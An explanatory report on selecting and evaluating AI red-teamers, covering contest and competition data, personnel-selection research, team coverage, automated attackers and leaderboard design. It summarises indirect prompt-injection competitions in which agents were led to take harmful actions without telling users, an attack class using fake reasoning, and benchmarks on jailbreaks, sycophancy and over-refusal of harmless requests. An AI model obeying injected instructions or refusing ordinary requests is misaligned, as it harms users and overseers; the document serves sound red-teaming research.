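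The two measures overlap, since people learn from contests, but a contest count is a crude measure of learning. Someone who spent the day solving challenges and someone who watched both add one contest to their count. Self-selection may also have weakened the link between contest count and scores, because a first-timer who signs up for 24 hours of difficult puzzles may already know a good deal from courses or work. The selection can't have been very strict, though, because 12 of the 41 rated their knowledge at or near zero.

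Practice with AI also seems to have mattered. Tang and colleagues report that 64% of participants with little subject knowledge but plenty of AI practice achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. These percentages may be unreliable, because the study's own breakdown of participants implies that only three people can have combined little subject knowledge with plenty of AI practice, which is too few to produce a figure of 64%.

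The chat logs are better evidence. Participants with more AI practice succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. The more practiced group may also have been better at security, but Tang and colleagues' examples show that strong and weak players used the assistant differently. Strong players told it what they suspected and passed on intermediate results. Weak players often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then asked again when that failed.

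One player who reported no knowledge of any subject area came second among those with no experience. They used the assistant mainly to ask questions and solved several challenges that way. A knowledge score taken on the morning of the contest would not have measured how fast this person could learn.

The ranking also changed with the type of puzzle. Tang and colleagues ran 12 combinations of AI model and agent software on the same challenges without human help. The agents solved a larger share of the challenges than the human teams did in every category except reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its finished form. The best agent would have come second overall, with 4,900 of 7,700 points. Someone choosing between people and agents by total points alone would therefore have chosen badly for at least some reverse-engineering tasks.

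### Fifty people and most of the successes

In large public competitions, a small group usually produces most of the successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without telling the user. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the successes.

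Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. But the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the attempts. The averages below assume that the same 50 people head both lists.

| | Attempts per person | Successes per person | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4,780 | 152 | 3.2 |
| Other 414 participants | 79 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

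Members of the top group had about sixty times as many successes on average because they made about sixty times as many attempts. Skill may have affected who kept going, since people who succeed early have more reason to continue. Individuals within each group may also have differed greatly. But the concentration of successes alone is not evidence that a few people were unusually good.

Success per attempt would be a fairer measure if all participants had faced the same targets, but they chose their own. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The site hid the models' names, but participants could see which ones their attacks worked on. Someone who spent three weeks on the most robust model could have been the best attacker and still had one of the lowest success rates.

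Counting successes is also a poor way to measure discovery. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all submitted by one participant, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three of the next four groups also came from one person each. On a leaderboard of successes, the 63 attacks would count as 63 achievements, although they were variations on one idea.

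An earlier exercise avoided the problem of self-chosen targets by assigning models at random. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models. Again, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged about 28. Most of the workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded volume.

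Random assignment would have allowed fair comparisons between workers, but two features of the data made any differences hard to explain. Workers rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4, so a confident worker could look like an effective one. Ganguli and colleagues also collected the attack data anonymously, so although a survey of 115 workers showed that roughly two-thirds had a college degree, they could not check whether those with degrees did better.

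Other competitions also provide little information about their participants. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a challenge to find harmful results from image generators, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 made submissions. They were also anonymous. The organisers offered leaderboard places and a chance to publish, and aimed their publicity at academics, so the participants were probably not typical of people who attack image generators.

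Who counts as a successful red-teamer can depend as much on how success is defined as on the people themselves. In the contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), competitors solved nine of ten challenges within a few days, and nobody solved the tenth. Of the prompts they formally submitted, 83.2% worked, compared with 7.7% of those they tried in the contest's playground. Some teams built software to test prompts in bulk, so a high score could reflect good tools or good organisation. The 2025 competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had separate rewards for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break something, which could go to different people.

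### Doctors, engineers and crowds

The developer of a medical chatbot might want to know whether doctors or security specialists would find more flaws. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) had a group of 80 clinicians, students of medicine and engineering, and technical professionals test four versions of ChatGPT in teams. They wrote 376 prompts, and 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate. The results combine all the teams, so they can't show which participants found the most flaws.

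The examples suggest that how much medical training helps would depend on the flaw. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors. One gave 30 November as the due date for a patient whose last period began on 1 September, which anybody could see was wrong. Another response filled in a fictional patient's medical history, and a reviewer noticed racial stereotypes only by comparing it with histories for patients of other races. Medical training would help more with a subtly wrong treatment plan, which is probably one reason Chang and colleagues had six medically trained reviewers check every response.

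Which prompts exposed a problem also depended on the model being tested. For 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer version did not. Chance explains some of these differences, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, a participant who found little wrong with GPT-3.5 might have looked much more effective against a later version.

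Comparisons between separate exercises are even harder to interpret. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises from companies and a public event. Subject experts examined risks in more detail, while crowds mostly stayed with risks where they could succeed easily. But the crowds had time limits and could use the models only through an ordinary interface, while the experts had fewer limits on time and computing and sometimes had access to versions without safety measures. Under the same conditions, the crowds might also have examined risks in more detail.

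Instructions also differ, and can change the results even when the attacker stays the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works, 38 of which involved human testers. Expertise requirements ranged from none stated to professional licences, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises with people to name different risks, and gave them to one language model, which made 22,500 attacks.

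Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined what counted as harmful. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than moderately specific ones. People may not respond to wording as a language model does, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. But if one team of experts gets examples and another gets definitions, a difference in their results need not mean that one team is better.

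These conditions also affect what a developer can conclude when testers find nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. A developer who trusts a team because of its qualifications could easily overlook this. Even an excellent team might have had too little time, or spent it looking for the wrong kind of flaw.

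### The missing general score

None of these exercises appears to have measured participants' general ability, and the records don't link success at finding flaws to exam results, intelligence tests or ratings from other games. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the correlation of 0.88 that Panfilov and colleagues found for language models, and their forecast about human testers remains untested.

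Degrees and job titles are a poor substitute for measuring what someone knows. Two doctors with the same credential may differ widely in medical knowledge, and both may know nothing about how chatbots fail. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge of the task is a better guide to who succeeds than the number of contests attended, but the knowledge they measured was specific to the contest. Someone could know a lot about cryptography without having unusually high general ability, or have that ability and know little about cryptography.

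LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) already has half of the data for a better test. It reports thousands of players, each rated on attacks against identified models. Comparing those ratings with the players' scores from outside the game would show how well general ability carries over to red-teaming. The same records could also show whether some players do unexpectedly well against one model.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) covers contests in ordinary software security in which 156 teams wrote programs, attacked other teams' programs or, in most cases, did both. Researchers can therefore compare a team's skill at building secure software with its skill at finding flaws, though building secure software is a narrower skill than general ability. Everyone in the first of these contests had also passed online courses in subjects such as software security and cryptography, so range restriction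 would probably make any relation between the two skills look weaker than it is among programmers at large.

A study of human red-teamers would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and several of the competitions had more than twice that many. With 41 people, as in Tang and colleagues' study, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 for a standard test to distinguish it from zero. Organisers would have to give participants a short ability test at registration, assign the targets themselves and allow everybody the same number of attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to people who enter such contests, and a sample of 85 would be too small to reveal much about differences among the best few.

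## Choosing people and models to test an AI system

A developer has to choose testers even if nobody has measured how well general ability predicts success at red-teaming. Employers face the same problem with other jobs, and psychologists have spent decades comparing selection methods.

### What predicts performance in other jobs

The validity of a selection method is the correlation between people's scores on it and their performance at work. An influential 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave cognitive ability tests a validity of 0.51, close to the highest of the methods it listed. Paul Sackett and his co-authors revised the figures in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates.

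| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings | Higher scorer of two is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
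| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. In a work sample test, applicants do part of the job. The last column gives the 2022 estimates as percentages, using the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier figures for language models. All of these methods fall well below the 84% for attacking models chosen across a wide range of capability.

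Newer data changed some of the estimates, but the main dispute is about range restriction. Employees' scores usually vary less than applicants' scores, so earlier reviewers adjusted the observed correlations upwards. They based the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and later followed up those who were hired. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whose employers had mostly chosen them in other ways. Sackett and colleagues argue that scores were much less restricted in those studies, so the adjustment was too large.

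*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that making no adjustment assumes too much. It cites evidence that employees' scores on cognitive tests spread only about 70% as widely as applicants' scores, and older reviews that found similar correlations in studies of employees and studies of applicants. If the 0.31 correlation for cognitive tests includes no adjustment, adjusting for a 70% spread would raise it to about 0.42, the same as for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter among existing employees, but consider it implausible that most of them were hired very selectively on something closely related to the test.

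Recent data support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the validity of cognitive tests at 0.22 in studies from this century. Sackett and colleagues cite a similar estimate from 113 studies, 0.23 after adjusting for range restriction. They suggest that modern jobs depend more on teamwork and less on the individual output that mattered in manufacturing.

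When an employer uses several methods together, cognitive tests also add less than they once seemed to. Leaving the cognitive test out of a set of six methods lowers the validity of the combined score from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new estimates, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older ones.

These findings support testing red-teamers on tasks close to their actual work. The results of Tang and colleagues' hacking contest also suggest this, because knowledge of the subject predicted scores better than the number of past contests did. But the personnel studies measure overall job performance, which combines many tasks over a long period. A developer may care only about how many flaws a tester finds in one system in two weeks, and the tester's particular strengths and blind spots matter more in such a short job.

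There may be no comparable validation study for red-teamers. Job knowledge could be less useful in red-teaming than in accounting, because a tester who has memorised last year's jailbreaks may know little that works on this year's models.

### A trial on systems with known flaws

A developer could instead give candidates a work sample of red-teaming:

1. Choose several systems that differ in their developers, safety training and tools, including some similar to the system that needs testing.
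2. For each system, list flaws that earlier testers have found but nobody has published.
3. Give every candidate the same instructions, access and time.
4. Record which flaws each candidate finds, along with any that were not on the list.

The flaws must be unpublished because a candidate could otherwise succeed by remembering them. This applies to language models too, since their training data may include published attacks. The last step matters because a list of known flaws favours people who search in the same places as earlier testers. Someone who finds three new flaws and none of the listed ones might be the best candidate.

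The main difficulty is the number of trials. Suppose one candidate finds 30% of the flaws and another finds 20%, and each attempt to find one flaw counts as a trial. After n trials each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/n) = √(0.37/n)

| Trials per candidate | Standard error of the difference | Better candidate scores higher | Standard test detects the difference |
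|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6 points | 77% | 11% |
| 50 | 8.6 points | 88% | 21% |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 95% | 38% |
| 290 | 3.6 points | over 99% | 80% |

With 20 trials per candidate, the standard error is larger than the ten-point difference the trials are supposed to detect. Having an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 290 trials each. A developer who only needs to pick one of the two candidates can run far fewer, because the better one will come out ahead 95% of the time after 100 trials each.

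The formula assumes the two candidates' results are independent. They usually won't be if both look for the same flaws, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. In the extreme case where the weaker candidate finds only flaws that the stronger one also finds, about 70 trials each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Extra trials on one system can't show whether a candidate merely happens to suit that system. Suppose each candidate's true success rate varies between systems with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If two candidates are compared on five systems, this variation alone gives the difference between their average success rates a standard error of about six points, however many trials they do on each. With 20 systems, it falls to about three points. A developer with a fixed number of trials should therefore usually spread them over more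 systems.

A language model can make hundreds of attempts overnight, but a person might need weeks to make as many. One compromise is to give every candidate a short trial, drop those who find almost nothing, and test the rest for longer.

### Why the two best testers may not be the best team

Most developers need more than one tester, and the best team depends on which flaws each member finds. A team's coverage is the share of a system's flaws that it finds. Suppose a trial system has 100 flaws. Tester A finds 50 of them, B finds 45 and C finds 20. A also finds 40 of the flaws that B finds, but only two of those that C finds. A and B together therefore have 55% coverage, while A and C have 68%.

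| Team | Individual finds added together | Found by both | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| A and C | 70 | 2 | 68 |

A developer who picked the two highest scorers, A and B, would miss 13 more flaws than one who paired A with C, the lowest scorer. Adding B to A and C would uncover at most five more flaws, because A has already found the other 40 that B found. C would be the wrong choice for a developer who could hire only one person.

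If A and B had searched independently, they would have found about 22 or 23 of the same flaws, since A finds half of all the flaws. They shared 40, which suggests that they use similar methods. Research on shared errors among overseers suggests that two language models from the same family could overlap in the same way. A developer who uses several models as attackers should therefore check how many of the same flaws they find before paying for all of them.

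A large overlap can also make a team overconfident. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. They multiply the sizes of the two samples and divide by the overlap. For A and B, this gives 50 × 45/40, or about 56 flaws. Having found 55, they would conclude that they had almost finished, although 45 flaws remained. The method assumes that the samples are independent, which is unlikely for two people with the same training. (For A and C, it gives 500, because they overlap less than independent testers would.)

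Coverage should also account for severity. If C's 18 additional flaws were trivial and B's five could cause serious harm, A and B would be the better team. The trial can guide only the choice of people, since nobody knows all the flaws in a new system.

### Can a diverse group beat the ablest people?

The best-known argument for choosing a mixed team comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their problem solvers look for the best of a set of answers. Each starts from some answer and improves it until it gets stuck. In a team, another member then continues from that point, until nobody can improve the answer.

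*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with an example that has four answers and three solvers. Each entry is the answer where a solver gets stuck.

| Starting answer and its value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b, 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c, 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d, 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

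Solver 1 is the best individual, but two copies of it working together still get stuck at b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then reach d, so together they always find the best answer. Solver 3 has the same average as solver 2 but adds nothing to solver 1, because it also gets stuck at b.

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that every other answer can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver has the highest average score. It also assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. A large enough random group will then include every kind of solver and always find the best answer. The same number of top performers, picked from a much larger pool, will all be copies of the top-scoring solver, so the group will sometimes miss the best answer and do worse than the random group.

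In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that this result is almost trivial. She also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further assumption that no two answers have the same value. With six kinds of solver, the corrected theorem compares a random fifty with the best fifty out of 10,000, and nearly all of that best fifty would be copies of one solver. Real job applicants are not copies of one another, so an employer cannot use the theorem to decide whom to hire. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies result from the simplified version they proved, and argued that in a more general version the top performers are only similar.

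Hong and Page's computer simulation does not depend on unlimited copies. Each solver searched a circle of 2,000 random values using three fixed step lengths. Ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, because groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random groups.

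Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that that measure counts a solver with the steps 1, 2, 3 and a solver with the steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both use the same three steps. They also built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. This supports coverage, rather than randomness, as the explanation.

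Grim and colleagues also found conditions under which a group of the best individual solvers beats a random group. On Hong and Page's random values, success on one problem did not predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers were only the luckiest. When neighbouring answers had similar values, skill carried over between problems and the group of top performers usually did slightly better. Giving the solvers a larger range of step lengths restored the random group's advantage. A red-teamer's high score on one system may also reflect a lucky match, which is another reason to try red-teamers on several systems.

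Romaniega proves a rival to Hong and Page's theorem in which ability beats diversity, using assumptions that exclude copies of the same solver. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models do not provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. In one of their runs, the worst solver scored 84.3 alone and the best 87.3, so choosing at random gave up very little ability. Red-teamers can differ much more, and a random group might include several people who find nothing.

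C is worth pairing with A because C found 18 flaws that A missed. A developer can measure this directly, without relying on the theorem. Differences in background may help identify people worth testing, but they don't guarantee that two people will find different flaws.

### When general ability should come first

A team that will test whatever systems arrive over the next two years cannot hold trials on them today. A general score may then be the best available guide, at least for choosing language models, because it is a good predictor of average attack success over many targets.

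General scores can rule out very weak candidates without a trial. They are less informative about the remaining candidates because those candidates' scores fall within a narrower range (range restriction).

Some flaws take long technical work to find, such as reading source code, building a tool and combining several small errors into one attack. If an attack has ten steps and all must succeed, a tester with a 95% chance of completing each step will succeed about 60% of the time, while one with a 90% chance will succeed only about 35% of the time. A small advantage in general competence can therefore make a large difference, although the gap would be narrower if testers could recover from mistakes.

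Cognitive tests make more sense for people who will learn the job after joining. Sackett and colleagues consider cognitive ability the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training, though at the time nobody had rechecked those estimates for the range-restriction problem. Work samples and job-knowledge tests don't suit applicants who have had no chance to learn the work. So a laboratory that trains beginners as red-teamers has more reason to use a cognitive test than one that hires specialists for a two-week exercise.

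### What laboratories and institutes ask for

Published recruitment criteria mostly concern relevant knowledge and completed work. OpenAI chooses outside testers by starting with the risks it wants to examine, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. For GPT-4, the areas included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI put more weight on misinformation and bias. It may also choose testers who differ in profession, education, age, location and language.

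Recruiting testers from different fields should increase coverage if they find different flaws, but a list of their professions can't show whether they do. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers explain why they included each member and ask what blind spots the team might have. A trial that recorded which flaws each person found could help with both.

Government institutes hire permanent staff who do research as well as attacks. *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement from Britain's AI Security Institute with a deadline of 30 September 2026, was open to engineers and scientists. The institute asks for hands-on research with language models, publications at leading machine-learning conferences, and experience writing code for experiments. It lists red-teaming only among the things that strong candidates "may also have". *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the advertisement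 for the institute's alignment red team, requires at least one substantial research project on leading language models.

A publication record is reasonable evidence that somebody can do research, but requiring one may exclude people who are very good at finding flaws and have never published. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a security research post that accepts certifications or practical experience in place of academic qualifications. The post does require practical skill in attacking systems or related research.

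Some organisations also select testers partly by results. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool to people who discovered new kinds of vulnerability in two of its open-weight models. Such a contest lets people without formal qualifications show what they can do, but it also favours those who can afford to work without guaranteed pay. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people $3,850 a week in the United States to do safety research with a mentor. It seeks fellows interested in a full-time job there but does not guarantee offers. Several months of supervised research give an employer a much longer work sample than an interview could.

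### Combining people with automated testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe a common division of labour in which people explore a new system and write the first successful attacks, then a model generates many variations that the developer can rerun on later versions. People are especially useful when a system has new abilities and nobody yet knows what a good automated test would measure.

The British institute's misuse team researches new attacks and builds automated tools to carry them out, according to the institute's call for applicants, *Expression of Interest*. Researchers are still working out how to combine human and automated testing. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, proposed a workshop partly to find ways of calibrating automated testing against human expertise.

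Automated testers can also discover attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by playing against a varied group of defending models that were also learning. An early version found a new class of attack, which presents the target with fake reasoning. In a replica of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, GPT‑Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that gap may arise because a program can make far more attempts than a person.

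OpenAI also compared GPT‑Red with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that was told to attack but had no special training. GPT‑Red got a coding agent to leak data in more of the ten test scenarios and used fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Ten scenarios are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, but the result suggests that training for the task matters in addition to general capability. Panfilov and colleagues' study of general-purpose attackers could not provide this kind of comparison.

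The human testers may have succeeded in some scenarios where GPT‑Red failed, even though GPT‑Red scored higher overall. Together they would cover 84% of scenarios if people succeeded only where GPT‑Red also did, and 97% if their successes never overlapped. A developer would need the results for each scenario to know how much the people added.

Human testers may add more after the developer repairs the system. OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct attacks. The training worked against that attacker, but KataGo also learned to resist particular adversaries and then lost to new ones. Testers whose methods weren't used in the training can give a better idea of which weaknesses remain. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT‑Red.

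## Designing leaderboards that show who can find weaknesses

A trial on systems with known flaws helps one developer choose among a few candidates. A public leaderboard of attackers, targets and overseers could let many developers share the cost of such trials. It would be worth building only if it predicted something existing leaderboards don't. That depends on how much of a model's performance a general capability score already predicts.

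### How much one number captures

Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how well one number summarises models' benchmark scores. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is the first component, and the larger its share of the total variance, the better the summary. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

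*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied principal component analysis to models' scores on twelve benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The share was lower, at about half, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a later analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI used different models and only benchmarks created since 2023, so the lower share doesn't show that models have become more specialised. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models with a high value on it were good at operating computers and bad at video, images and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name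 "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may improve many separate abilities in parallel because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look similar either way, but under the first explanation each new general model would automatically be a better attacker, while under the second, attacking skill would improve only if somebody worked on it. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second explanation. GPT‑Red's advantage over a general-purpose model also suggests the second.

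Benchmarks also correlate fairly well with one another. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Its own index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. The index's correlations are inflated, partly because it includes the same benchmarks. Some benchmarks also cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Such a wide range of models raises the correlations, which is the reverse of range restriction.

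In the largest analysis, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard of open models. They found that a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark best described the models' answers. They then re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each model. The new order correlated with the old one at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one stayed there. The adjusted order isn't necessarily the true one, since differences between contributors partly reflect real differences in training. Still, the top forty places depend so much on how the ranking is calculated that the leaderboard is a poor tool for choosing the best attacker.

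### Which safety scores follow general capability

Ren and colleagues also correlated the first component with a range of safety measures, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Safety measure | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Reading questions used in oversight research (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
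| Confidence that matches accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology (WMDP) | −0.88 |

A strong negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a strong positive one, so a model's general score predicts its hazardous biology knowledge fairly well. The measures in the middle of the table, including resistance to jailbreaks, need their own columns because their correlations with the general score are weak. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with zero.

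These models are now old, but newer tests show a similar gap. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Arena rating and its safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human-rights problems, GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models by 0.54 points, but it scored barely higher on avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower.

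A single safety score would not solve this problem either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models similarly, even when one was meant to measure knowledge and another reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same stated aim often ranked them differently. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a leaderboard that rewards refusal alone would favour models that refuse too much.

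Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks marked by a language model tended to agree with one another, and that sharing this method predicted agreement better than sharing an aim did. If the same model marks both the attack and oversight columns of a leaderboard, the two columns may agree partly because they share a marker.

### Seven possible designs

The designs below differ in the results they need and in how they fail.

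| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | Results that link all the players | One list | Hides interactions |
| A rating for each job | Separate attack, defence and oversight results | Three lists | Each list still averages over opponents |
| Full attacker–target table | Many attempts at every pairing | A success rate and margin of error for each pairing | High cost, lucky results |
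| Ability profile | Results, plus the abilities each target tests | Predictions for new targets | Abilities nobody thought to measure |
| Conditional ratings | Results sorted by language or task | A list for each condition | Too few results per list |
| Nash averaging | A complete table on one scale | A list that ignores copies | Unbreakable targets, sudden jumps |
| Voting | The order of the attackers on each target | One list | Ignores margins, counts copied targets twice |

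### Separate ratings for attack, defence and oversight

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as the overseen model. A leaderboard could extend this to three ratings, listing attackers, targets and overseers separately.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how much a combined safety score would hide. They ran 18 models on three tests. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, as an overseer would. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions an attacker has planted, and AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. In the figures below, 1 is the best possible score.

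| Model | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Each of these four models ranked first of all 18 in one column. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of those whose size is public, came first on AgentHarm but called nearly every safe record unsafe and was one of the easiest to hijack. A model gets credit on AgentHarm for not completing a harmful task, whatever the reason, so an incompetent model can score well.

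The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of test. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. In the version tested, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. An overseer that always answers "unsafe" catches everything and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

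Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the constant answer scores only 0.50. The formula also affects how closely the column follows general capability. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

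The same audit shows why a leaderboard needs many entries before anyone draws conclusions from it. Recognising safe records and doing well on AgentHarm appeared to conflict when the audit covered seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

Separate ratings for oversight and attack would keep readers from mistaking a good overseer for a good attacker. But a specialist who breaks only one kind of system would still rank near the bottom of the attack list.

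### Publishing the whole table

Publishing every attacker's success rate against every target would make that specialist visible. Panfilov and colleagues collected such a table using automated attackers, which make it practical to run the many attempts required.

A large table is also more likely to contain some high scores that are due to luck. Suppose 20 attackers each make 20 attempts against each of ten targets, and every attacker's true success rate is 30% on every target. The table has 200 entries, and there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a success rate of 60% or more. A reader would notice such an entry and might hire the attacker for that target.

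Margins of error help, but readers still tend to pick out the extreme entries. A safer leaderboard would publish an estimate between the observed rate and the rate predicted from the attacker's and target's averages. If real pairing effects have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, chance adds about as much variation again with 20 attempts, so the best estimate is roughly halfway between the two rates. An entry with an observed rate of 60% and a predicted rate of 30% would appear as 45%. With 200 attempts, the same entry would appear as about 57%, because chance would add much less variation.

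The table has no column for a system that nobody has attacked yet, which is the one a developer is usually about to release.

### Ability profiles and conditional ratings

An ability profile is meant to show who can find a particular target's weaknesses. Each attacker gets several ability scores, and each target gets a difficulty score and a weight for how much each ability matters. In a simple version, the log-odds of success are the weighted sum of the attacker's ability scores minus the target's difficulty.

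Suppose one attacker scores 2 for persuasion and 0 for reading code, and a second scores the reverse. A new coding agent has a difficulty of 1, and its developer judges that attacks on it depend one quarter on persuasion and three quarters on reading code. The first attacker's log-odds of success are 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, a 38% chance. The second attacker's are 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5, a 62% chance. The developer can therefore choose the second attacker before anyone has attacked the agent.

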